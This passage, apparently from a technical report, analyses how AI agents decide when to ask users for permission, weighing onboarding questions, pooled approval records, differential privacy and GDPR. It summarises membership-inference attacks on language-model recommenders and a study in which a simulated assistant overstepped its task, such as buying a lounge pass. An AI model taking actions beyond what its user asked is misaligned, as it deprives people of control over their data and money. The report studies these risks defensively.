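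A user's free-text statement may not give the agent any permission. "I share location only for navigation" is a rule the agent can follow, but "I don't worry much about privacy" describes an attitude. That attitude makes her approval more likely, but it doesn't authorise the agent to send anyone her passport. Similarly, if she answers two questions and the agent infers ten more settings for her profile, she has given only two permissions. The agent can get the other ten by showing her the list to approve, as the Carnegie Mellon assistant did, although the longer the list, the more likely she is to accept it without reading it.

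She also can't foresee every case. In the study by Groschupp and colleagues, participants denied 60 per cent of requests that named only the app and the data. They denied only 8 per cent of requests that followed an action they had started and that the action required, such as access to the camera for taking a photograph. The two groups contained partly different requests, so context doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, someone who says no to a general question may well say yes when she can see what the access is for.

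The agent should offer the user "ask me when it comes up" alongside yes and no, and treat "never" as a separate answer. If a kind of action didn't exist when she signed up, such as enrolling her face with an airline, the agent has no answer from her and should ask. It could also repeat the important questions after some months, since she may have forgotten what she allowed.

### Asking at sign-up or at first use

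Android used to show a list of every permission an app requested before installation, and the user had to accept the whole list or do without the app. In their study of LBE users, Liu and colleagues cite interviews in which people paid little attention to these screens and poorly understood what they were granting. Android later replaced the screens with a question when an app first needs access. The old screens are only partial evidence against onboarding questions, because they gave users no choice about individual permissions. But like onboarding questions, they appeared before users knew what they would use the software for.

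At first use, the woman can see which hotel wants the scan and why, but she has to be available to answer. LBE's users had 20 seconds to answer a request before the app treated their silence as a refusal.

The best time to ask also depends on how many people will face the request. Suppose 30 of every 100 principals will at some point need the assistant to send a passport scan. Asking everyone at sign-up takes 100 questions, and asking at first use takes 30. Sign-up is better only if the interruption and delay make a question in the middle of a task more than 3.3 times as burdensome as one at sign-up. If 90 of the 100 will need to share a calendar, that threshold falls to about 1.1 times. A question that also reveals a good deal about a principal's other preferences can be worth asking early even if the request itself is rare.

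Smullen and colleagues combine questions at the outset with questions at first use. A new user answers between two and six questions on average, depending on the number of profiles, and the system assigns her a profile. It recommends a setting only where at least 80 per cent of people with that profile agree on it, and otherwise asks her at first use.

A simulated user with 36 apps, three kinds of data and three purposes would have to answer 324 questions to decide every setting herself. With about 30 questions in total, the system got 78 per cent of the settings right, leaving about 71 wrong. With about 45, it got 85 per cent right, leaving about 49 wrong. The 15 extra questions each prevent about one and a half mistakes on average, so they are worth asking if a wrong setting is at least two-thirds as bad as having to answer a question. The simulation extrapolates from six apps per person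 and assumes that people always answer correctly.

Agreement of 80 per cent may be enough for recommendations that the user can reject. It is too low for an agent that acts without asking, because up to one person in five with the same profile would object. The decision rule requires much closer agreement, even for the hotel deposit. So for serious acts, the agent can use the profile to choose which questions to ask, but it still needs the principal's answer as permission.

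Smullen and colleagues' models also use facts about the person, such as her age, education and marital status. The researchers point out that she may not want to disclose these to get help with her privacy settings, in which case the system would have to ask more questions or make less accurate recommendations.

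## What pooling approval records costs in privacy

Population priors, peer groups and privacy profiles all require collecting approval records from many people. Those records can reveal a good deal about the people in them.

### What an approval record reveals

Each record in Wu and colleagues' study contained a request, the tool involved, the type of data and the decision. In one example, a user asks for last year's tax filing, a tax tool requests their social security number, and the user refuses. The record shows which service the person uses and what they won't give it, even though it contains no tax figures. Other tools in the study included a bank, a hospital booking service and the dating app Tinder.

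Refusals can be revealing even when the data stays private. Suppose the woman with the conference trip lets her assistant share her calendar with anyone she books with, except on alternate Thursdays. Someone who reads her approval record may suspect regular medical treatment without seeing the calendar. If she stops sharing her location with her husband in March and her bank statements in April, the reader may also suspect that the marriage is in trouble.

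Jenkins and colleagues give similar examples of what ordinary behaviour can reveal. A user who turns down an agent's suggestion to go for a run may reveal something about their physical state, and one who often has messages read aloud may reveal poor eyesight. A designer therefore can't make a pool safe just by leaving out data that people usually consider sensitive.

### Contributors and newcomers

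Pooling approval records can harm a contributor if somebody works out from the pool what she allowed or refused. It can also harm a newcomer who has contributed nothing, because the agent may use other people's records to infer something about her.

In a hypothetical example, 200 of 5,000 contributors refuse to share their calendars with their employers but share them with a hospital. Of these 200, 160 are in long-term medical treatment. When a newcomer gives the same two answers, the company pooling the records can infer with 80 per cent confidence that she is also in long-term treatment. The inference reveals no contributor's secret, and removing any one contributor would hardly change it.

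Methods that hide individual contributors therefore do little to protect a newcomer. For that, the designer has to limit what the system infers about her and who sees those inferences. For instance, the agent could estimate whether she would share her calendar without estimating anything about her health, and keep the estimate on her own device.

### How a pooled figure can expose one answer

Suppose an assistant tells its users what share of people like them allow a certain request. On Monday, 45 of the 50 people in a group allow it, so the figure is 90 per cent. On Tuesday one more person joins the group, and the figure falls to 88.2 per cent, or 45 of 51. Anyone who knows who joined can work out that she refused.

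In *You Might Also Like* (2011), Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues showed that changes over time can expose people in much larger systems. They studied websites that recommend books, music or films through collaborative filtering and publish lists of related items. An attacker already knows some of the target's choices and watches the lists for those items. If a new item rises in many of the lists at about the same time, the attacker infers that the target has just chosen it.

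| System | What the attacker already knew | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunch, which asked users personal questions | 15 answers per volunteer, 30 per simulated user | 5 volunteers, 8 simulated users | A third of hidden answers with no errors; 78% right for simulated users when guessing every answer |
| LibraryThing, a book catalogue | 200 books per user | 3 | 6 inferences per user at 90% accuracy, or 58 at 50% |
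| Last.fm, a music service | Each user's 500 most-played tracks | 9 | For one user, 7 correct inferences at 70% accuracy, or 557 at 21% |
| Simulation with Netflix ratings | Half of each user's ratings | About 1,570 targets among 10,000 users | 4.5% of a month's ratings at 90% accuracy |

The attack differs from ordinary prediction. On simulated Hunch users, the attack's guesses were right about 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 34 per cent for a predictor that used the same published statistics. The attack also works best when few people resemble the target, and it fails if the target isn't in the data.

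The tests on real websites involved few people, and the attacker needed to know a lot about each of them. Last.fm was harder to attack partly because it published only one update during the experiment, which combined four months of activity by millions of users. A permission assistant would be most exposed if it used small peer groups and updated its figures after every answer. Keeping the figures hidden would greatly reduce the risk, although the settings it recommends could still reveal something about those figures.

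An attacker can also create false accounts. Calandrino and colleagues describe a system that recommends whatever a user's nearest neighbours have chosen. The attacker fills several accounts with about eight items they know the target has chosen, which is usually enough to single out one person among hundreds of thousands. Each false account's neighbours are then the other false accounts and the target, so any new recommendation must come from the target's history. If an assistant based its recommendations on only a few neighbours, someone who knew eight of a former partner's permission settings could learn others this way.

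*You Might Also Like* (2011), a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, warns that any feature that adapts to sensitive actions may leak them. An agent that adapts its questions to other people's approvals may therefore leak those approvals.

### Records inside a language model

A designer could also put other people's approval records in a language model's prompt as examples, or train the model on them. Either way, an attacker may try membership inference, which means working out whether the system used a particular person's record.

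He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, tested prompts that contained one to ten other users' histories and recommendations. The attacker knew the target's history and past recommendations, but could only send requests and read the replies. One attack submitted the target's history as if it were the attacker's own and counted how many of the past recommendations came back. Another replaced some items in the history with unrelated ones. If the recommendations barely changed, the model was probably still following the target's example in the prompt.

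Both attacks worked well on open models with data about films, books and beauty products. The researchers then told the models not to reveal whether they had seen a user. This stopped an attacker who asked outright but often failed against requests that looked normal. A second model that checked the replies helped with the beauty product data but was less reliable with the other data.

The attacker already knew the contents of the target's record and learned only that it was in the prompt. That would still be a serious leak if everyone in the pool were a patient at the same clinic. The researchers chose the examples at random, but a real service might choose the people most similar to whoever is asking. An attacker could then get the target's record into the prompt by submitting her history. Wu and colleagues' hybrid model avoids this weakness because its prompt contains predictions about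 the user instead of other people's records.

Membership inference is harder when the records are in the training data. *Membership Inference Attack against Large Language Model-based Recommendation Systems* (2025) cites evidence that traditional attacks do about as well as chance against large language models, though it reports success with a new method. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) note in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that the strongest attacks usually require the attacker to train many comparison models, which is difficult at the scale of large language models.

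But a model can still retain individual answers. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's choices between two responses, which are much like yes-or-no approvals. They tested how well an attacker who knew both responses could guess which one a person had preferred. Without protection, training improved the attacker's accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points more on choices in the training data than on other choices. With any of the four protective methods they compared, the difference was below one point.

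### Adding noise to an approval rate

These protective methods add randomness so that nobody can tell much about one person's answer from the result. Differential privacy measures this protection. A method is ε-differentially private if, for any two pools that differ only in one person's answer, no result is more than e^ε times as likely with one pool as with the other. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

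Suppose each principal in a group contributes one yes or no, and everyone knows the size of the group. Changing one answer changes the number of approvals by at most 1, so the company can achieve ε-differential privacy by adding to the count a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and scale 1/ε. This random number is as likely to be positive as negative, and its standard deviation is √2/ε.

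With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. Someone who thought there was an even chance that the woman had said yes could become at most 62 per cent sure after seeing the figure, even if they knew everybody else's answer. The noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 people, which is 5.7 percentage points in a group of 50 and 0.06 points in a group of 5,000.

This is a problem for peer groups, which are more useful when their members are more alike and so tend to be small. If a company divides 5,000 people into 100 groups of 50, it can publish a rate for every group with the same protection, because each person's answer affects only one rate. But the noise in each rate, measured in percentage points, is 100 times what it would be for the whole pool. The most restrictive profile in the Carnegie Mellon field study contained two people, so the noise in its rate would have a standard deviation of 141 percentage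 points.

The noise can change what an agent does. Suppose 45 people in a group of 50 would let the agent pay a hotel deposit, and the threshold for acting without asking is 95 per cent. The true rate is 90 per cent, so the agent should ask. But the noise has a 14 per cent chance of lifting the published rate above the threshold, in which case the agent pays deposits for everyone in the group without asking.

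To guard against this, the designer can subtract a margin from the published count. The noise has a 5 per cent chance of adding more than 4.6 people, which is 9.2 percentage points in a group of 50. With this margin, the estimate for a group of 50 in which everybody approves would typically be about 91 per cent, so the agent would ask. Such a group would need about 92 members to reach the 95 per cent threshold, and about 920 to reach the 99.5 per cent threshold for sending a passport scan. These figures allow only for the noise, and having few answers adds further uncertainty.

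### How repeated releases use up the budget

Designers often call ε a privacy budget because each new release from the same answers uses some of it. As Jiang and colleagues explain, the ε values of the releases add up. If a company publishes the same count 100 times with fresh noise and ε = 0.5 each time, the total is 50. Someone who averages the 100 figures reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 2.8 people to 0.28, and can usually work out the exact count.

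If the company wants a total of 0.5 over ten releases, it can use only 0.05 for each. The standard deviation rises to 28 people, or 57 percentage points in a group of 50 and 0.6 points in a group of 5,000.

Publishing rates for different kinds of request has the same effect if each person contributes an answer to all of them. With 40 kinds of request and a total privacy budget of 0.5 per person, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 113 people. This makes the rates useless for a group of 50, but for a group of 5,000 the noise is a tolerable 2.3 percentage points. Forming the peer groups also uses some of the budget, because it requires the same records.

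A company doesn't have to publish rates often, though. Once it has released a noisy rate, agents can use it repeatedly without further loss of privacy. The company could publish new rates every few months and send them to every device. The agents would be slower to reflect changes in what people allow, but a new principal's own answers would soon count for more than the pooled rate anyway.

### Where the records are kept

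So far, the company has held everybody's true answers and added noise only to what it published. Adding the noise centrally keeps the error small, but contributors have to trust the company and its security.

With local noise, each device randomises its answer before sending it. In a method called randomised response, the device sends the true answer with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and the opposite answer otherwise. With ε = 0.5, about 62 per cent of the answers are true. The company can correct the overall rate because it knows how often devices send the opposite answer, but it can't tell whether any one answer is true. The noise no longer comes from one random number, so the error is much larger:

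| Noise at ε = 0.5 | Who sees the true answers | Standard deviation, group of 50 | Standard deviation, group of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The company | 5.7 points | 0.06 points |
| Local | Only the principal's device | 28 points | 2.8 points |

A company that uses local noise needs about 1,200 people to match the precision that central noise gives with 50. Randomising the answer also doesn't hide which question was asked. If a device reports whether its owner would send test results to a fertility clinic, the company can infer that the owner uses the clinic, whichever answer it receives. To prevent this, devices could also send random answers about services their owners have never used.

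Jiang and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when training protects people's choices. One method was randomised response, which changes some choices before training. They compared it with their own method, PrivDPO, in which the trainer sees the true choices but adds noise to their effect on the model. The figures show how often training moved a model towards the response that people preferred, where guessing would score 50 per cent:

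| Protection | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 2.5 (3B) | Pythia (2.8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 64.8% | 62.5% |
| PrivDPO, ε = 1 | 64.9% | 63.6% | 59.8% |
| Randomised response, ε = 1 | 62.7% | 60.3% | 58.8% |
| PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | 61.1% | 59.4% | 56.9% |
| Randomised response, ε = 0.5 | 59.0% | 58.6% | 54.6% |

At ε = 1, PrivDPO lost 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points, which seems a small loss. But each ε covers a single choice, so someone who contributed 40 approvals would have much weaker protection overall. Jiang and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work. PrivDPO also treats the text of each example as public, which is reasonable for public posts but not for requests to an assistant.

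Standard differentially private training protects the text as well. When Jiang and colleagues tried it on the Qwen model, accuracy was only 55 per cent, even with a weak privacy guarantee (ε = 16), and training took six times as long. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that private fine-tuning didn't sufficiently prevent membership inference. Training instead on artificial preference data generated under differential privacy brought the attacks close to random guessing.

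In federated learning, the records stay on people's devices. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changes in the model to a server, which combines them. These changes can still reveal what is in the records. If a device has recorded one new refusal since its last update, the change it sends will largely reflect that refusal. An attack cited by He et al. infers individual choices from a federated recommender. Federated learning therefore also needs either added noise or a way to let the server see only the combined changes from many devices.

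A new principal's answers and profile can also stay on her own device. The company sends every device the same questionnaire and the approval rates for each profile, and her assistant works out which profile fits her. This protects newcomers better than adding noise to the pool does. The rates could come from paid volunteers who agree to contribute, as Wu and colleagues' participants did, though survey answers may differ from decisions in real use.

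But keeping a principal's profile on her device does little for her privacy if the assistant sends the profile to a language model on a company's servers with each request. Jenkins and colleagues suggest processing sensitive data on the device or within one institution, but note that this doesn't remove the need for consent. The assistant could also stop drawing on the pool and contributing to it after the first few weeks, since other people's records add little once a principal has a history of her own.

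### Pooling needs its own legal basis

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to approval records that a company can link to a person. It doesn't apply to truly anonymous statistics, but a company that calculates them from personal records must still follow the regulation while doing so.

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a company must collect data for specified purposes and not use it in incompatible ways. A principal approves a deposit to pay the hotel, but the company wants to use her approval to predict what strangers would allow. The GDPR generally accepts statistics as a compatible purpose if there are safeguards. However, recital 162, part of the regulation's explanatory text, describes statistical results as not being used to support decisions about particular people. An agent makes such a decision when it uses a population prior to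 decide whether to ask a new principal. A company would therefore be unwise to rely solely on the statistics provision.

Jenkins and colleagues point out that an agent's memory makes purpose limitation harder to apply, because the agent may later combine stored information in ways nobody foresaw.

The company also needs a lawful basis for pooling. It can probably justify recording a principal's answer as necessary for the service she asked for, but that justification doesn't cover using the answer for other customers. For that use, it might claim a legitimate interest in improving its product, but it would have to weigh that interest against hers, and she could object. If the records reveal health, religion or sexual orientation, the rules are stricter, and the company will often need her explicit consent.

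Pooling may therefore require another onboarding question, such as "May we use your answers to help set up other people's assistants?" The company can't infer her consent from most people's agreement, for the same reason that their approvals can't authorise sending her passport. It also shouldn't require her to say yes before she can use the assistant, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given.

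Asking for consent to pool records also makes the pool less representative if wary people are less likely to agree. Suppose 60 per cent of principals would let an assistant send a passport scan. If 80 per cent of them agree to pooling but only 40 per cent of the others do, the approval rate in the pool is 75 per cent. A company that respects people's privacy choices can therefore end up with an agent that shares newcomers' data too readily, unless it corrects for the people who declined.

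Contributors can also withdraw consent. Leaving a contributor out of the next count is simple, but removing the influence of their answers from a trained model is much harder. Jenkins and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with deleting experiences from an agent's memory once they have become part of how the agent works.

A newcomer has her own rights under the GDPR, which defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their preferences, health or behaviour. Placing her in a wary or relaxed group fits that definition, so the company should tell her about it and let her see and correct the data it holds about her.

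If an automated decision has a legal effect on someone, or affects them to a similar degree, the company can make it automatically only in limited cases, such as with their explicit consent, and must usually let them ask for a human to review it. A decision to share a calendar with a hotel probably doesn't have such an effect, but a decision to send a medical history to an insurer might.

The company can't avoid these duties by keeping no records. Jenkins and colleagues note that the GDPR requires the company to be able to demonstrate compliance, and a log of what the principal authorised contains much the same sensitive details as a pool. They suggest restricting who can read such logs and storing routine records separately from those needed as evidence, with different rules on how long to keep each.

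### False accounts that distort the pool

False accounts can also change what an agent does for real people. Suppose 40 of the 50 people in a peer group would let a booking site keep their passport scans. If the site creates 150 accounts that join the group and always approve, the approval rate rises from 80 to 95 per cent. The same rise in a group of 5,000 would take 15,000 accounts, so small groups are easier to distort as well as harder to protect.

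Differential privacy limits the influence of each account, but not that of 150 accounts acting together. A mistake in the pool can also affect more than the approval rate. In Wu and colleagues' study, the language model tended to follow the collaborative filter's predictions even when they were wrong. Requiring a verified identity for each account would make false accounts harder to create, but the company would then hold proof of each person's identity alongside the record of what they refuse to share.

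## The four methods compared on one new principal

In her first few weeks, the woman with the conference trip might face 30 requests from her assistant: 20 to read her music listening history, eight to disclose calendar details and two to send a passport scan. If one question costs her 1, the inputs are as follows:

| Request | Number | Chance she approves (p) | Loss from an unapproved act (L) | Expected cost of acting without asking, per request |
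|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read listening history | 20 | 0.98 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Disclose calendar details | 8 | 0.80 | 20 | 4 |
| Send passport scan | 2 | 0.46 | 200 | 108 |

These numbers are illustrative, and the losses are guesses. Two of the probabilities come from Wu and colleagues, whose participants nearly all agreed about listening history but withheld passport information 54.0 per cent of the time. The calendar figure comes from the invented groups of relaxed principals (70 per cent of people, who approve 97 per cent of requests) and wary ones (30 per cent, who approve 40 per cent).

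To simplify the comparison, we assume that each act is worth at least 2.5 to her, so doing nothing is never the best option. We also assume that she answers every question correctly and that the agent learns nothing from her answers. The totals leave out the loss of privacy from pooling, and they don't show whether she has authorised the acts.

### What each method costs

Under default-deny, the agent asks about all 30 requests, at a cost of 30.

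With a population prior, the agent acts without asking only when that has a lower expected loss than asking. It reads the listening history without asking, for an expected loss of 20 × 0.1 = 2, and asks about the other ten requests, which adds 10, for a total of 12. The whole reduction of 18 comes from no longer asking about the listening history. An agent that never asked would have an expected loss of about 250, mostly from the passport.

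The total of 12 is an average across principals. If the people who object to sharing their listening history always object, the total is 10 for 98 people in 100 and 110 for each of the other two.

A peer group helps only with the calendar. If the agent correctly places a relaxed principal, eight disclosures made without asking add 8 × 0.03 × 20 = 4.8 to the total instead of 8, and the total falls to 8.8. If it places a wary principal in the relaxed group, they add 8 × 0.60 × 20 = 96, and the total is 100. The correct placement lowers the total by 3.2, while the mistake raises it by 88. If the agent is equally accurate for both groups, it must therefore place people correctly more than 92 per cent of the time to do better than the population prior.

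An onboarding question that identifies her group correctly 95 per cent of the time just clears that bar. The expected cost of the 30 requests is then

- 0.95 × 8.8 + 0.05 × 12 = 8.96 for a relaxed principal
- 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 100 = 16.4 for a wary one

The weighted average is 11.2, and the question itself brings the total to 12.2.

| Method | Listening history | Calendar | Passport | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
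| Default-deny | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| Population prior | 2 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Peer group, relaxed principal placed correctly | 2 | 4.8 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Peer group, wary principal placed correctly | 2 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Peer group, wary principal placed in the relaxed group | 2 | 96 | 2 | 100 |
| One onboarding question (cost 1) | 2 | 7.2 | 2 | 12.2 |

So over 30 requests, asking the onboarding question does slightly worse than using the population prior. The totals are equal at about 37 requests, and over 300 requests in the same proportions, the onboarding question has the lower total, 113 against 120.

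### If the agent learns from her answers

If one answer settled every later request of the same kind, default-deny would have the lowest penalty of the four methods. The agent would ask once each about music, the calendar and the passport, for a total penalty of 3.

People are often inconsistent, more so in some domains than in others. Wu and colleagues found that about 85 per cent of participants allowed everything or refused everything in each of two domains, entertainment and smart-home tasks. For shopping, finance and travel, the figure was between 32 and 44 per cent. The agent can therefore probably learn more from an answer about music than from one about travel documents.

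Wary principals in the calendar example decide case by case, so one approval isn't enough for the agent to stop asking. With L at 20, the agent needs a 95 per cent chance of approval before it stops, which it reaches after three approvals in a row. Waiting for a fourth is slightly better, because it identifies more of the wary principals who happened to approve the first three requests. If the agent stops asking after four straight approvals, and otherwise keeps asking, the average loss over the eight calendar requests is 7.3 and the total is 11.3.

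That is less than the 12.2 for the onboarding question. Over 300 requests, the total for an agent that stopped asking after six straight approvals would be about 104, which is also less than the 113. Questions about real requests can provide much of the information an onboarding question would, and each answer also settles a decision.

### If her attention falls, or the passport matters more

Her attention now falls with each question as she habituates. The chance that she approves something she objects to is zero at the first question and rises by 2 percentage points with each later one. These lapses are mild compared with those of the Claude Code testers, most of whom approved a dangerous command even early in a session. The requests arrive in random order. The table also shows results for a loss of 2,000 instead of 200 from an unapproved passport scan.

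| Method | Original assumptions | Attention falls | Passport loss of 2,000 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default-deny | 30 | 103 | 30 | 666 |
| Population prior | 12 | 34 | 12 | 209 |
| Peer group, relaxed principal placed correctly | 8.8 | 11 | 8.8 | 30 |

A larger passport loss changes nothing by itself, because all these methods already ask about the scan and she always answers correctly. Once she can make mistakes, the size of that loss matters more than anything else in the example. Default-deny then does worst because it uses up her attention on 20 questions about music.

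The order of the questions also matters. If the agent asks about the passport first, falling attention raises the loss only to 18 for the population prior and to 43 for default-deny.

The content of the question also affects how many mistakes she makes. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 29 of 120 with one that focused on consequences. Most of the improvement seems to come from giving people the facts, since a plain chronological log reduced the number to 39, and the further drop from 39 to 29 may be chance. The better prompts also slightly reduced approval of legitimate requests, from 91.7 to 85.8 per cent.

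With error rates like these, asking about a passport scan no longer keeps the expected loss low. The two questions leave an expected loss of 119 if she approves 55 per cent of the requests she objects to, and 52 if she approves 24 per cent. The assumption that doing nothing never has the lowest expected loss also fails. At the higher error rate, asking is better than leaving the scan unsent only if sending it is worth more to her than about 131 times the trouble of answering a question, and few hotel bookings are worth that much.

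### A combined policy

The population prior in this example is already a mixture of methods, because the decision rule makes the agent ask wherever other people's answers don't settle the matter. A designer can go further and choose a method for each class of action, according to how much a mistake would matter and how far people disagree:

| Class of action | Example | Method for a new principal |
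|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, wide agreement | Listening history | Population prior, or one onboarding question if the request will recur often |
| Moderate stakes, groups differ | Calendar details | Ask at first, then offer a standing permission; use the peer group to decide how soon |
| High stakes, people disagree | Passport scan | Default-deny with no end date |
| Nobody has answered yet | Enrolling her face with an airline | Default-deny until there are answers to learn from |

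An onboarding question can be worthwhile even for listening history. Twenty unasked requests have an expected loss of 2, and one question has a loss of 1. If people are consistent about music, the question also spares the two in 100 who object a loss of 100 each. Adding four or more questions about the calendar and two about the passport brings the total to about 10.3, only a modest improvement on 12. The better reason for the combined policy is that her answers give the agent permission, whereas it can rely on the prior only for acts that her request or a general permission already covers.

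Some of this already exists in practice. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that do scientific computing. By default, an agent can read logs and edit files in the user's own project without asking, but must ask before it writes anywhere else or submits a workflow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends sorting actions into three tiers. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions right away. For medium-risk actions, it notifies the user and allows a short time to cancel, such as 30 seconds, and for high-risk actions it waits for approval. A user who is in a meeting may not see the notification in time to cancel.

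Both schemes sort actions by risk without accounting for disagreement between people. Letting an agent read without asking is sensible for a project's log files, but a personal assistant can upset people just by reading. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people were asked to allow or deny each action of a simulated assistant, and only 12 let it read their private messages. Wu and colleagues suggest making no automatic predictions for the types of data that people disagree about most, which would put the passport in the right row of the table.

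Users seem to favour sorting by stakes as well. In the ConLeash study by Li and colleagues, 14 of the 16 participants said they would let a language model approve actions for them only in low-stakes tasks. The participants also wrote 48 fixed prohibitions, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of them. The other three were vague, such as "don't touch my photos".

### Tests of combinations on new users

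None of the studies here tests the whole policy. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) comes closest. It used permission decisions that 131 Android users made on their phones. For each user, the researchers trained a model on the other 130 users' decisions and used it to predict that user's decisions.

With no answers from the new user, the model's median accuracy was 66.6 per cent. The researchers then added the user's answer to the first request of each kind, as a default-deny period would, and tested the model on later requests. After 12 answers, accuracy reached 96.8 per cent. Android's own rule is to ask once for each app and type of data and reuse that answer from then on. With the same number of questions, its error rate was about 15 per cent.

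The benefit depended on the person. About half of the users, whom the researchers call "Defaulters", tended to allow or deny requests regardless of context, and the model had learned nearly all it could about them after six questions. The other users' answers depended on context, such as whether the app was visible on the screen. For them, the model needed seven questions to match Android's rule.

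The researchers also tested whether the model's confidence indicated how accurate it was for each user. After 12 answers, the model had at least one low-confidence prediction for ten of the 131 users. Its median accuracy was only 60 per cent for those ten, compared with 98 per cent for everybody else. An agent could use low-confidence predictions to identify the principals it should keep asking, although more questions may not help if their answers follow no pattern the model can detect.

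This was a simulation on recorded answers, so the model's mistakes affected no one. Even 96.8 per cent isn't high enough for every request. If 3.2 per cent of the model's approvals were wrong, acting without asking would be better only where a mistake is less than about 31 times as bad as a question. That is true of the listening history and perhaps the calendar, but not the passport. *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)* describes a classifier of this kind built into Android.

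Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, tested a population prior followed by five onboarding questions. Their system learns how preferences correlate across many people, then chooses each question based on the previous answers. They scored its responses from 0, for a generic response, to 100, for one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. Across four subjects, the population average scored 72 to 82 alone and 77 to 87 with the five questions. A language model that wrote its own questions without the population data scored 18 to 31.

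As in the 30-request example, other people's answers helped most, and the questions added a little. But the users were simulated, and the preferences concerned the style of an answer, such as formal or chatty, where a wrong guess does little harm.

Yan tested real people, and the results were less encouraging. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the participants had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group had to allow or deny every action. A second group had to decide on only ten, including all seven that went too far, because a model let the other eight through. A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

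Setting rules reduced the number of questions from 18 to 10.9, but the time saved was not statistically reliable once Yan counted the time spent on the rules. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they mostly postponed the decision. People who decided on every action themselves blocked 60 per cent of the actions that went too far, and those with the model blocked 54 per cent, but the group with rules blocked only 40 per cent. Most of the rest went ahead because a participant said yes when asked.

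Perhaps people who had just set rules felt protected and looked less closely at each question, but the study can't show this. Yan also recruited extra participants for the group with rules alone, so the comparison isn't fully random. An action outside the task isn't necessarily one the participant minded. The assistant asked 31 people in that group about phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and all of them said yes. Some may have been glad of the help.
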